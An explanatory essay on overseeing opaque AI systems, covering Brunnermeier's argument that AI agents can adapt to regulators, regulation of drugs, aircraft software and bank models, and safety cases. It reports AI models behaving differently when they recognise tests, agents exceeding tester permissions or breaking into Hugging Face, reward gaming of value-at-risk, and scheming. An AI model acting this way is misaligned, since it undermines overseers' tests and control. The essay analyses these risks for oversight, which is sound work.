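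Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they seem to measure different things. Someone can know what makes each neuron active without knowing what the neurons do together. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a single word of output may depend on thousands of neurons at once. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks together form part of a plan to take over the world. As with Zittrain's drugs, the danger may lie in the combination, and nobody would discover it by labelling the two neurons separately.

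Reliable labels would still help with debugging. Programmers give functions names such as "average payment", and a stack trace is useful largely because people can read those names. If OpenAI had known what most of GPT-4o's neurons responded to, it could have compared their activity before and after the update and perhaps noticed that the ones connected with praise had become more active. Its testers, who were uneasy about the update, would then have had something specific to investigate.

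### Repair without an explanation

Developers may not have to wait for such labels if they can remove faults without explaining them. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research, had mitigated ten target failures. If this approach works widely, developers could reduce many known faults without knowing their causes.

This wouldn't be debugging in the ordinary sense, because nobody would have found the cause. But safe use requires only that harm stay within the accepted limit, and people have often kept it there without a full explanation. Exchanges agreed on new trading halts months before investigators published their account of the Flash Crash. Anthropic's engineers withdrew a change from Sonnet 4 without ever reproducing the bug in that model.

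After the first Comet crash, engineers modified every part they suspected, but a second crash followed. The modifications could help only if one of the engineers' guesses was right, whereas a trading halt works whatever made prices fall. Retraining a network to fix a known failure is more like modifying the Comet than halting trading. It changes the answers to the requests used in training and to others that the network processes in a similar way, but nobody can list those others. The same fault may return when someone words the request differently.

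An automated search for repairs can turn up a useless change that passes the test by luck. Suppose a program tries 100 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Developers can address this by testing the winning change once more on cases that weren't used in the search, where a useless change again has only a 5% chance of passing.

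A mitigation reasonably counts as a repair if it works on new cases, including some designed to bring the fault back, and the network still passes its old tests. By that standard, developers can repair a network without knowing why it failed, but the repair may not last. A programmer who discovers that a calendar fails in leap years can write the reason beside the corrected line, so that the next programmer knows not to undo it. A network developer who knows only that a mitigation works can't tell which later changes would undo it, and has to repeat the tests after every update.

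## Does it matter that an AI system can adapt to its overseers?

Repeating tests after every update helps only if a network behaves in use as it did in the tests. Engineers and doctors seldom have to worry about this, because steel ropes and drugs don't behave differently when they are being tested. People do, for example during a school inspection, and some AI systems may too. Brunnermeier argues in his Jackson Hole paper that society's experience with opaque but passive things is therefore a poor guide to AI agents.

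### What a drug can't do

People could use aspirin without knowing its mechanism partly because its effects were stable and it couldn't tamper with the evidence about itself. Brunnermeier adds that drugs are also bounded, meaning they act in few enough ways for a limited set of trials to cover them. He thinks a broad index fund is similar enough to a drug for a regulator to approve it once.

An AI agent that gives financial advice may lack all three properties. Its developer keeps updating it, it could produce false records of its own work, and it can do more as its capabilities grow. Brunnermeier therefore wants regulators to approve each generation of such agents separately and to be able to withdraw that approval.

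### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Rules can also change the behaviour they are meant to control. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is a warning about predictions that ignore this. Suppose a railway carries 100,000 passengers a day at $3 each and has inspectors on every train, who cost $20,000 a day. Only 1% of passengers don't pay, which costs the railway $3,000 a day. The manager assumes that this rate will stay the same without inspectors, and dismisses them to save $20,000 a day. Once passengers notice, the share who don't pay rises to 15% and the daily loss to $45,000.

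Economists usually deal with this by modelling what people want. If the fine is $60, a passenger who cares only about money will pay the $3 fare as long as the chance of a fine is above 1 in 20. The manager could have worked this out before changing the policy, because she knows how passengers value money.

Brunnermeier thinks this remedy can't be used for AI agents, because nobody can translate what their weights make them pursue into terms an economist could use. He also expects the agents to adapt to a new policy faster than people do. Economists could still vary an agent's inputs and test different versions of it, but what they learn under one set of rules may not hold under another.

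Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Brunnermeier's example is value-at-risk, a common measure of how much a portfolio could lose. A daily value-at-risk of $1 million at the 99% level means that losses should exceed $1 million on only one day in 100.

Suppose a bank trains an AI system to make as much profit as possible while keeping value-at-risk low. One strategy is to sell insurance against market crashes, which earns $20,000 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $5 million on the remaining day. The large loss happens on fewer than one day in 100, so value-at-risk doesn't count it and the strategy appears to carry no risk. On average, the strategy loses about $1 million every 200 days, but it would score very well in training if the data included no crash.

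The system in this example can adapt to its overseers without deceiving anyone or even representing that it has overseers. Bankers similarly designed securities before 2008 to meet the rating agencies' published criteria. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to distrust any single target, whether a person or an AI system is pursuing it.

### Asymmetric understanding and move 37

Overseers can still manage an agent that adapts to them if they can predict how it will adapt. Brunnermeier worries most about asymmetric understanding, in which the agent can reliably predict what people will do but they systematically misread it.

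Asymmetric understanding differs from asymmetric information. The seller of a used car may know that the gearbox is worn when the buyer doesn't, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can pay a mechanic to inspect it. Under asymmetric understanding, more facts would not be enough because people would lack the concepts to interpret them. The definition excludes a system that behaves erratically, since such a system doesn't understand people either. It also excludes two AI traders that can't predict each other.

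Brunnermeier gives two reasons to expect such an asymmetry. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and some systems also use trial and error to find strategies that no person has shown them. He concedes that people keep some advantages, such as local and private knowledge missing from the training data.

His main illustration comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game. Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake. DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone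 was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

According to Brunnermeier, understanding was asymmetric when AlphaGo made the move, but the asymmetry ended once experts grasped the logic behind it. People can therefore overcome an asymmetry by learning, though perhaps too late, as AlphaGo had already won the game. In his slides, Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could set similar traps for a central bank, for example by arranging their positions so that the bank has to rescue them.

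AlphaGo did not reliably anticipate people in every position either. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game of the match, which helped him win.

However, understanding move 37 did not make people as good at Go as the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

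People learned from these programs mainly by using them. Fan Hui, a professional who had spent months playing against AlphaGo, saw the point of move 37 within about ten seconds. *Computers and chess masters* describes research showing that the quality of human decisions in Go rose by about two percentage points within two years of a free program of this kind appearing in 2017. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly.

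Go is an unusually easy subject for people to learn from AI, because both players can see the whole board and every game has a clear result. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machines' strategies changing how people solve problems. A regulator who wants to learn from a strange trade can't see every trader's position, and may never find out whether the trade was clever or a mistake.

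### Why a trading halt may not be enough

Brunnermeier accepts that trading halts have helped to contain sudden crashes, but he calls them partly an illusion under asymmetric understanding, because AI traders could exploit the halt rule. They might sell earlier and faster as prices approached the threshold, trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions to profit from the auction when trading resumed.

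He is also doubtful about a "kill switch" that would turn AI trading off. Suppose a firm's AI system has bought $100 million of shares and is selling futures to protect against a fall in price. If the switch stops it after $40 million of futures, the firm still has $60 million of unprotected shares, and a 5% fall would cost it $3 million. Many firms would be in this position at once, and the programs that normally buy from them would be off too. If human traders could no longer replace those programs, the authorities might not dare to use the switch.

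Brunnermeier's main alternative is to divide the market in advance into one venue for slow, simple orders from people and another for fast orders from AI systems. If AI trading failed, people could keep trading in the slow venue, and the regulator could let essential business move there. He compares this to the watertight compartments of a ship. Dividing the market would make trading more expensive in normal times, but would also keep human traders in practice.

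Someone could get around the plan by asking an AI system what to buy and then typing the order into the human venue. Separation can also do harm. For example, a break between two linked markets may have worsened the Flash Crash.

Brunnermeier also suggests requiring human approval for large trades, but he acknowledges that people who can't understand a trade will approve it blindly, which makes someone liable without giving anyone control. Another of his proposals would bar AI models from sale until the supervisor has a more capable one. The supervisor would then depend on a model that it couldn't understand either. He raises much the same objection himself to using panels of AI systems to check other AI systems.

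Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, not a forecast, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. Saphir reported for Reuters that central bankers at the symposium were more concerned with more immediate problems. Brunnermeier's argument may still reach more people, because Germany plans to nominate him as chief economist of the European Central Bank, according to The Irish Times' *Germany nominates Markus Brunnermeier to succeed Philip Lane as chief economist* (2026).

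### People adapt to rules too

Markets, companies and bureaucracies also adapt to the rules that govern them. Banks look for loopholes and officials manipulate their statistics, but governments still manage to regulate them. At Jackson Hole, the economist Raghuram Rajan asked in *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”* whether people are any less misaligned or easier to explain than AI, and listed ways in which finance already copes with these problems. Some of these methods carry over to AI better than others.

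| Protection | How it works with human traders | What may change with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, collateral and margin | They absorb losses, whatever the cause. | An agent may find risks that the required amounts don't cover. |
| Limits on scale and leverage | They cap the damage one trader can do. | Little, if the limits are simple and a separate system enforces them. |
| Money at stake | Traders fear losing their own money. | The owner can lose money, but the agent has none of its own. |
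| Supervision | Inspectors can read the records and question the trader. | The agent's explanation may not describe what produced the trade. |
| Diversity and competition | Traders make different mistakes. | Many firms may use the same few models. |

Rajan suspects that the greatest danger is AI systems all doing the same thing at once. To test how likely this was, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly, and got three different versions. This is weak evidence, because traders who word their reports differently can still all sell on the same morning. There is also some evidence against him. Itay Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania says that trading algorithms can coordinate to create bubbles that end in crashes, according to CNA's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*. Brunnermeier cites research in which simple algorithms that learn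 by trial and error coordinated more than language models did.

The protections in the first two rows need the least knowledge of a trader's motives. The next two rely heavily on what regulators share with the people they regulate. Even a regulator who has never traded a share knows what it is like to want a bonus and fear prison. This shared experience doesn't always prevent fraud. Nick Leeson hid losses that destroyed Barings, a British bank, in 1995. But once investigators found the account he had used, they could understand what he had done and why.

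The threat of prison might deter an AI agent's owner, but not the agent itself. Brunnermeier agrees that opacity doesn't remove the responsibility of the firms that build or use these systems. Heavy fines would give those firms a reason to restrict their agents or do without them. But a firm can't learn from fines which restrictions will work on an agent it doesn't understand.

Brunnermeier's definition also makes AI look less exceptional than he suggests. In a well-known guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to average 50 will say 33, while someone who anticipates this will say 22. The second player can predict the first, who guesses wrongly about her. Brunnermeier admits that this meets both conditions of his definition, but he doesn't count it as a real difference in understanding,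 because both players think about the game in the same terms. The first player could follow the second's reasoning as soon as someone explained it.

So regulators have been outwitted before, but an opponent whose reasoning they couldn't follow even with help would be new. Nobody has shown that today's AI agents combine such opaque reasoning with a reliable ability to predict people, and Brunnermeier himself lists measuring the gap between AI's understanding and society's as a task for future research. The reply therefore refutes the claim that people can't govern anything that adapts to them, but it is less convincing for agents whose adaptations nobody can explain, especially where the available protections depend on knowing the agents' motives.

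### When a model recognises a test

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, and in 2026 some agents went beyond what their testers had permitted. These findings make good test results weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a hospital tests a network that recommends dangerous doses in 2% of ordinary cases but never in cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine test cases out of ten, a test of 300 cases has a 55% chance of showing no failures. The hospital would then use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 1%, half the true rate. Only about 30 of the 300 cases would have shown how the network behaves in ordinary use, but the hospital would have no way to know that.

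Bad test results are still informative when an AI system can adapt to its overseers. If a network recommends a fatal dose in a test, the result shows that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

The findings don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. Researchers designed many of the experiments to provoke such behaviour, and the agents in the 2026 incidents had fewer safeguards than usual. Brunnermeier concludes only that the behaviour is possible, and that passing a test before release may be weaker evidence of how a model will behave afterwards.

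Regulators have already dealt with ordinary machines that behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during normal driving. Investigators could then look for the code responsible and question the people who had written it. They could not do the same with a neural network, because nobody writes the rule it uses to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

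Measuring ordinary use can still work for neural networks. A hospital can have doctors check a random sample of the system's real recommendations, chosen afterwards so that nothing in the original request marks it as a test. But if the hospital acts on recommendations before they are checked, the doctors can discover a fatal dose only after a patient has received it.

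## Who has to understand what before a system is put to use?

Doctors who check a neural network's recommendations have to know enough medicine to recognise a bad one. Patients don't need this knowledge, and the network's developer needs a different kind. Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, described four such roles in a January 2022 paper comparing machines with bureaucracies and markets.

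| Role | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | someone who applies for a driving licence | a system that takes account of their circumstances |
| User | a driver with an automatic gearbox | the ability to operate it |
| Partner | an officer who decides whether to fire at an aircraft that a machine calls hostile | a grasp of the machine's strengths, weaknesses and uncertainty |
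| Overseer | a designer or regulator | knowledge of how the system works and how it could fail |

Danzig thinks that the people a system is used on seldom care how it works. A caller stuck in an automated telephone menu mainly resents that none of the options fits his problem. People who work with a system need to understand more, because they combine its output with information it lacks, such as whether the country is at war.

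Opacity matters most to overseers, who have to look for dangers that nobody has reported. "While trust is a prerequisite for use, distrust is an imperative for oversight", Danzig writes. He admits that expertise doesn't remove all opacity. Security experts still overlook flaws in ordinary software, even though they can in principle follow every step it takes.

Chatbots make it harder to distinguish users from partners. A gearbox has a few settings, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine has to judge whether the answer fits their own case. So many more people need a partner's understanding than Danzig's examples suggest.

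He concludes that overseers should keep assessing intelligent machines after approving them, as organisations do with junior officials. An official passes an exam, serves probation, and gains or loses authority depending on how the work goes. The comparison is imperfect because an official with ten good years is still the same person, whereas an update can replace a network overnight.

Danzig's description of AI is also out of date. Ten months before ChatGPT appeared, he said machine learning finds correlations without any insight into causes, which is a poor description of agents that write software and carry out long tasks. But his advice depends mainly on the fact that these systems change and are used in situations nobody tested, and that is at least as true of today's agents.

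### Medicines

Regulators also oversee systems, and the law does not always require them to know how a product works. Under US law, a company must show that a new drug is safe and, through well-controlled studies, that it is effective before selling it. Congress added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, in response to thalidomide. In a typical study, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, so a large difference in results is probably due to the drug.

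The company doesn't have to know why the drug works. If nobody knows, labelling rules require the label to say so, as lithium's does. But the company must describe the drug's ingredients and manufacture in detail. Regulators can then be fairly sure that patients will receive the same substance as the people in the studies.

Studies of a few thousand people can miss a drug's rare side effects, so monitoring continues after approval. Companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

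### Aircraft software

The rules for aircraft software come closest to requiring full understanding. Developers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept. They derive each program's requirements from what the aircraft must do, then write code to meet them. In the most critical programs, they must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. This should expose code that serves no current purpose, such as the abandoned function in Knight Capital's trading software.

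The tests must also show that each condition in the code affects the program's decision. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle. Testers try it with both conditions true, then with each one false in turn. Ten conditions combined this way need only 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

Neural networks don't fit this scheme. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. But nobody can trace a network's weights to the aircraft's requirements. Developers can trace the ordinary code that runs the network only as far as the definition of the network itself.

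The FAA therefore wants to gain experience with less critical uses first. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Developers can assess each version of a learned system before release. With a learning system, they would have to assess the learning process itself, which the FAA says needs further research. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

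One method under study limits the harm a neural network can do without explaining how the network works. A simple program monitors the network's output and switches to a backup if the output crosses a set limit. The FAA asks why, if the backup is certain to be safe, designers wouldn't use it all the time. Designers would have to show that the network does the job better in ordinary conditions and that the program switches to the backup soon enough in other conditions.

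Another approach requires evidence that the developers have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers the last of these the hardest to establish for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies this approach to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway, a function in the most critical class.

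Europe has begun with general rules, which are still proposals. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and draft guidance covering more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in June 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should suit the safety risk and the setting. If people fully and independently check an AI tool's output, the tool may not need its own approval. But EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may trust the system too much or have no realistic chance to intervene.

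### Bank models

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In April 2026 US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends three kinds of check:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data. Where studying the theory is impractical, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.
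- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare its predictions with what happened. If a model says that losses will exceed $1 million on one day in 100, and they do so on ten of 250 days, the model is probably wrong. A correct model would give a result that bad less than once in 1,000 tries, if the days are independent.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

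The people who review a bank's model should be expert and independent, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Banks normally finish the review before using the model. If a bank needs the model urgently, it can start using it sooner, but should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

This advice is sensible but not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 text stated no such threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

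The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and change quickly. For now, the most detailed advice therefore covers the models that banks understand best, and banks have to choose suitable controls for generative AI and agents themselves. The law firm Davis Polk reports that regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

### General-purpose AI in Europe

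The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, what they designed it to optimise, and the reasons for their main choices. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do.

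The required documents must cover the relevance of the model's parameters "as applicable". That qualification probably means that the weights of a large model don't have to be explained, since nobody can explain them.

The Act adds duties for models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, then assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also explain to the Commission why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

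| | What developers must explain | What they can show by testing | What happens after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | ingredients and manufacture | safety and effect | Companies report side effects. |
| Critical aircraft software | the purpose of every piece of code | that the program meets its requirements | Regulators and manufacturers investigate faults. |
| US bank models (guidance only) | purpose, design and assumptions | accuracy | Banks compare predictions with results. |
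| General-purpose AI in the EU | training method and design choices | abilities and, for the largest models, dangers | Developers of the largest models report serious incidents. |

The rules for general-purpose AI are more like those for medicines than those for aircraft software, because developers explain how they made the product and test what it does. But test results go out of date much faster for a chatbot than for a drug.

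### What a safety case looks like

A safety case puts such evidence into an argument about one particular use. Suppose a hospital treats 20,000 fractures a year and wants a network to read the X-rays first. It will accept no more than three missed fractures a year. A short safety case might have three steps:

| Step | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses at most 1 fracture in 1,000. | It missed none in a test of 3,000. | The test images were unusually clear. |
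| The images in use will resemble those in the test. | The hospital uses the same scanners and blocks images from any others. | The hospital starts to treat more children, whose bones look different. |
| Doctors catch nine in ten of the fractures that the network misses. | In a trial, doctors caught nine in ten fractures that someone had falsely marked as clear. | The fractures that the network really misses are also harder for doctors to see. |

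If all three steps hold, the network misses at most 20 fractures a year and the doctors catch 18 of them, which leaves two. But if doctors catch only half of the fractures the network actually misses, ten remain and the case fails. To find this weakness, someone had to notice that the trial used ordinary fractures, but nobody had to explain the network's weights.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well. A case written only for release can come too late, as happened when models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A case for training is harder to write, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Whoever writes it has to argue from earlier models and from the controls around training.

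### Asking decision-makers what they understand

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think it no longer is, because companies are in a hurry and can have AI write the documents. They therefore want the person who approves a system to make a separate statement that others can test about their own understanding of the system.

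The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. For each, the decision-maker should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it, and revise it. Where they rely on someone else's expertise, they have to say so and give reasons for trusting that person. This applies the idea of collective understanding to a single decision.

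They also keep a list of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. A manager who needs only a test's result doesn't have to know how the test works. If she only half understands an assumption on which the whole argument rests, she has to learn more, find someone she has good reason to trust, or not approve the system. She should also record any unease she can't explain and look for its cause. OpenAI had no procedure for this when its testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off.

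Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks with a team of four, whose backgrounds included safety engineering and philosophy. Its members played the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software, but required a very low risk of injury and losses below $10 million. The team focused on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people who use it.

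The team tried to build on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published on scheming by its own models. This failed, partly because the case covered only use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and only severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. The team then limited the agent to product development and added controls. It eventually changed the decision as well, from whether to use the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

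The method helped the team find problems, and writing the statements made its members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on themselves. But the trial had no comparison group, and the method's inventor supported the team and co-wrote the paper. The team also devised tests of understanding, but nobody took them. The trial therefore shows that people can write such statements, but not that the statements would expose a manager who doesn't understand what she is approving. A chief executive may also rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that her trust in the whole chain is justified.

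### Documents without understanding

However, people can produce all these documents without understanding the system, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed more than a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it was full of errors and missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

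Adding a personal statement won't prevent this if AI can write it too. Barrett and colleagues suggest tests that are harder to fake, such as having the decision-maker defend the case without AI help or find the flaw in a plausible argument. The register is easier to manipulate, because a manager who wants to release a product has a reason to list only harmless gaps. Even an honest manager who passes every test can be wrong. The Comet's designers were wrong about fatigue, although they could have explained their reasoning very well.

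As a further protection, drug regulators repeat part of the work. The FDA usually receives data on individual patients, and its own statisticians reanalyse the data, so a well-written summary isn't enough to get a drug approved. The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. To use that power well, the Commission needs staff or outside experts who can design the tests and recognise a bad result.
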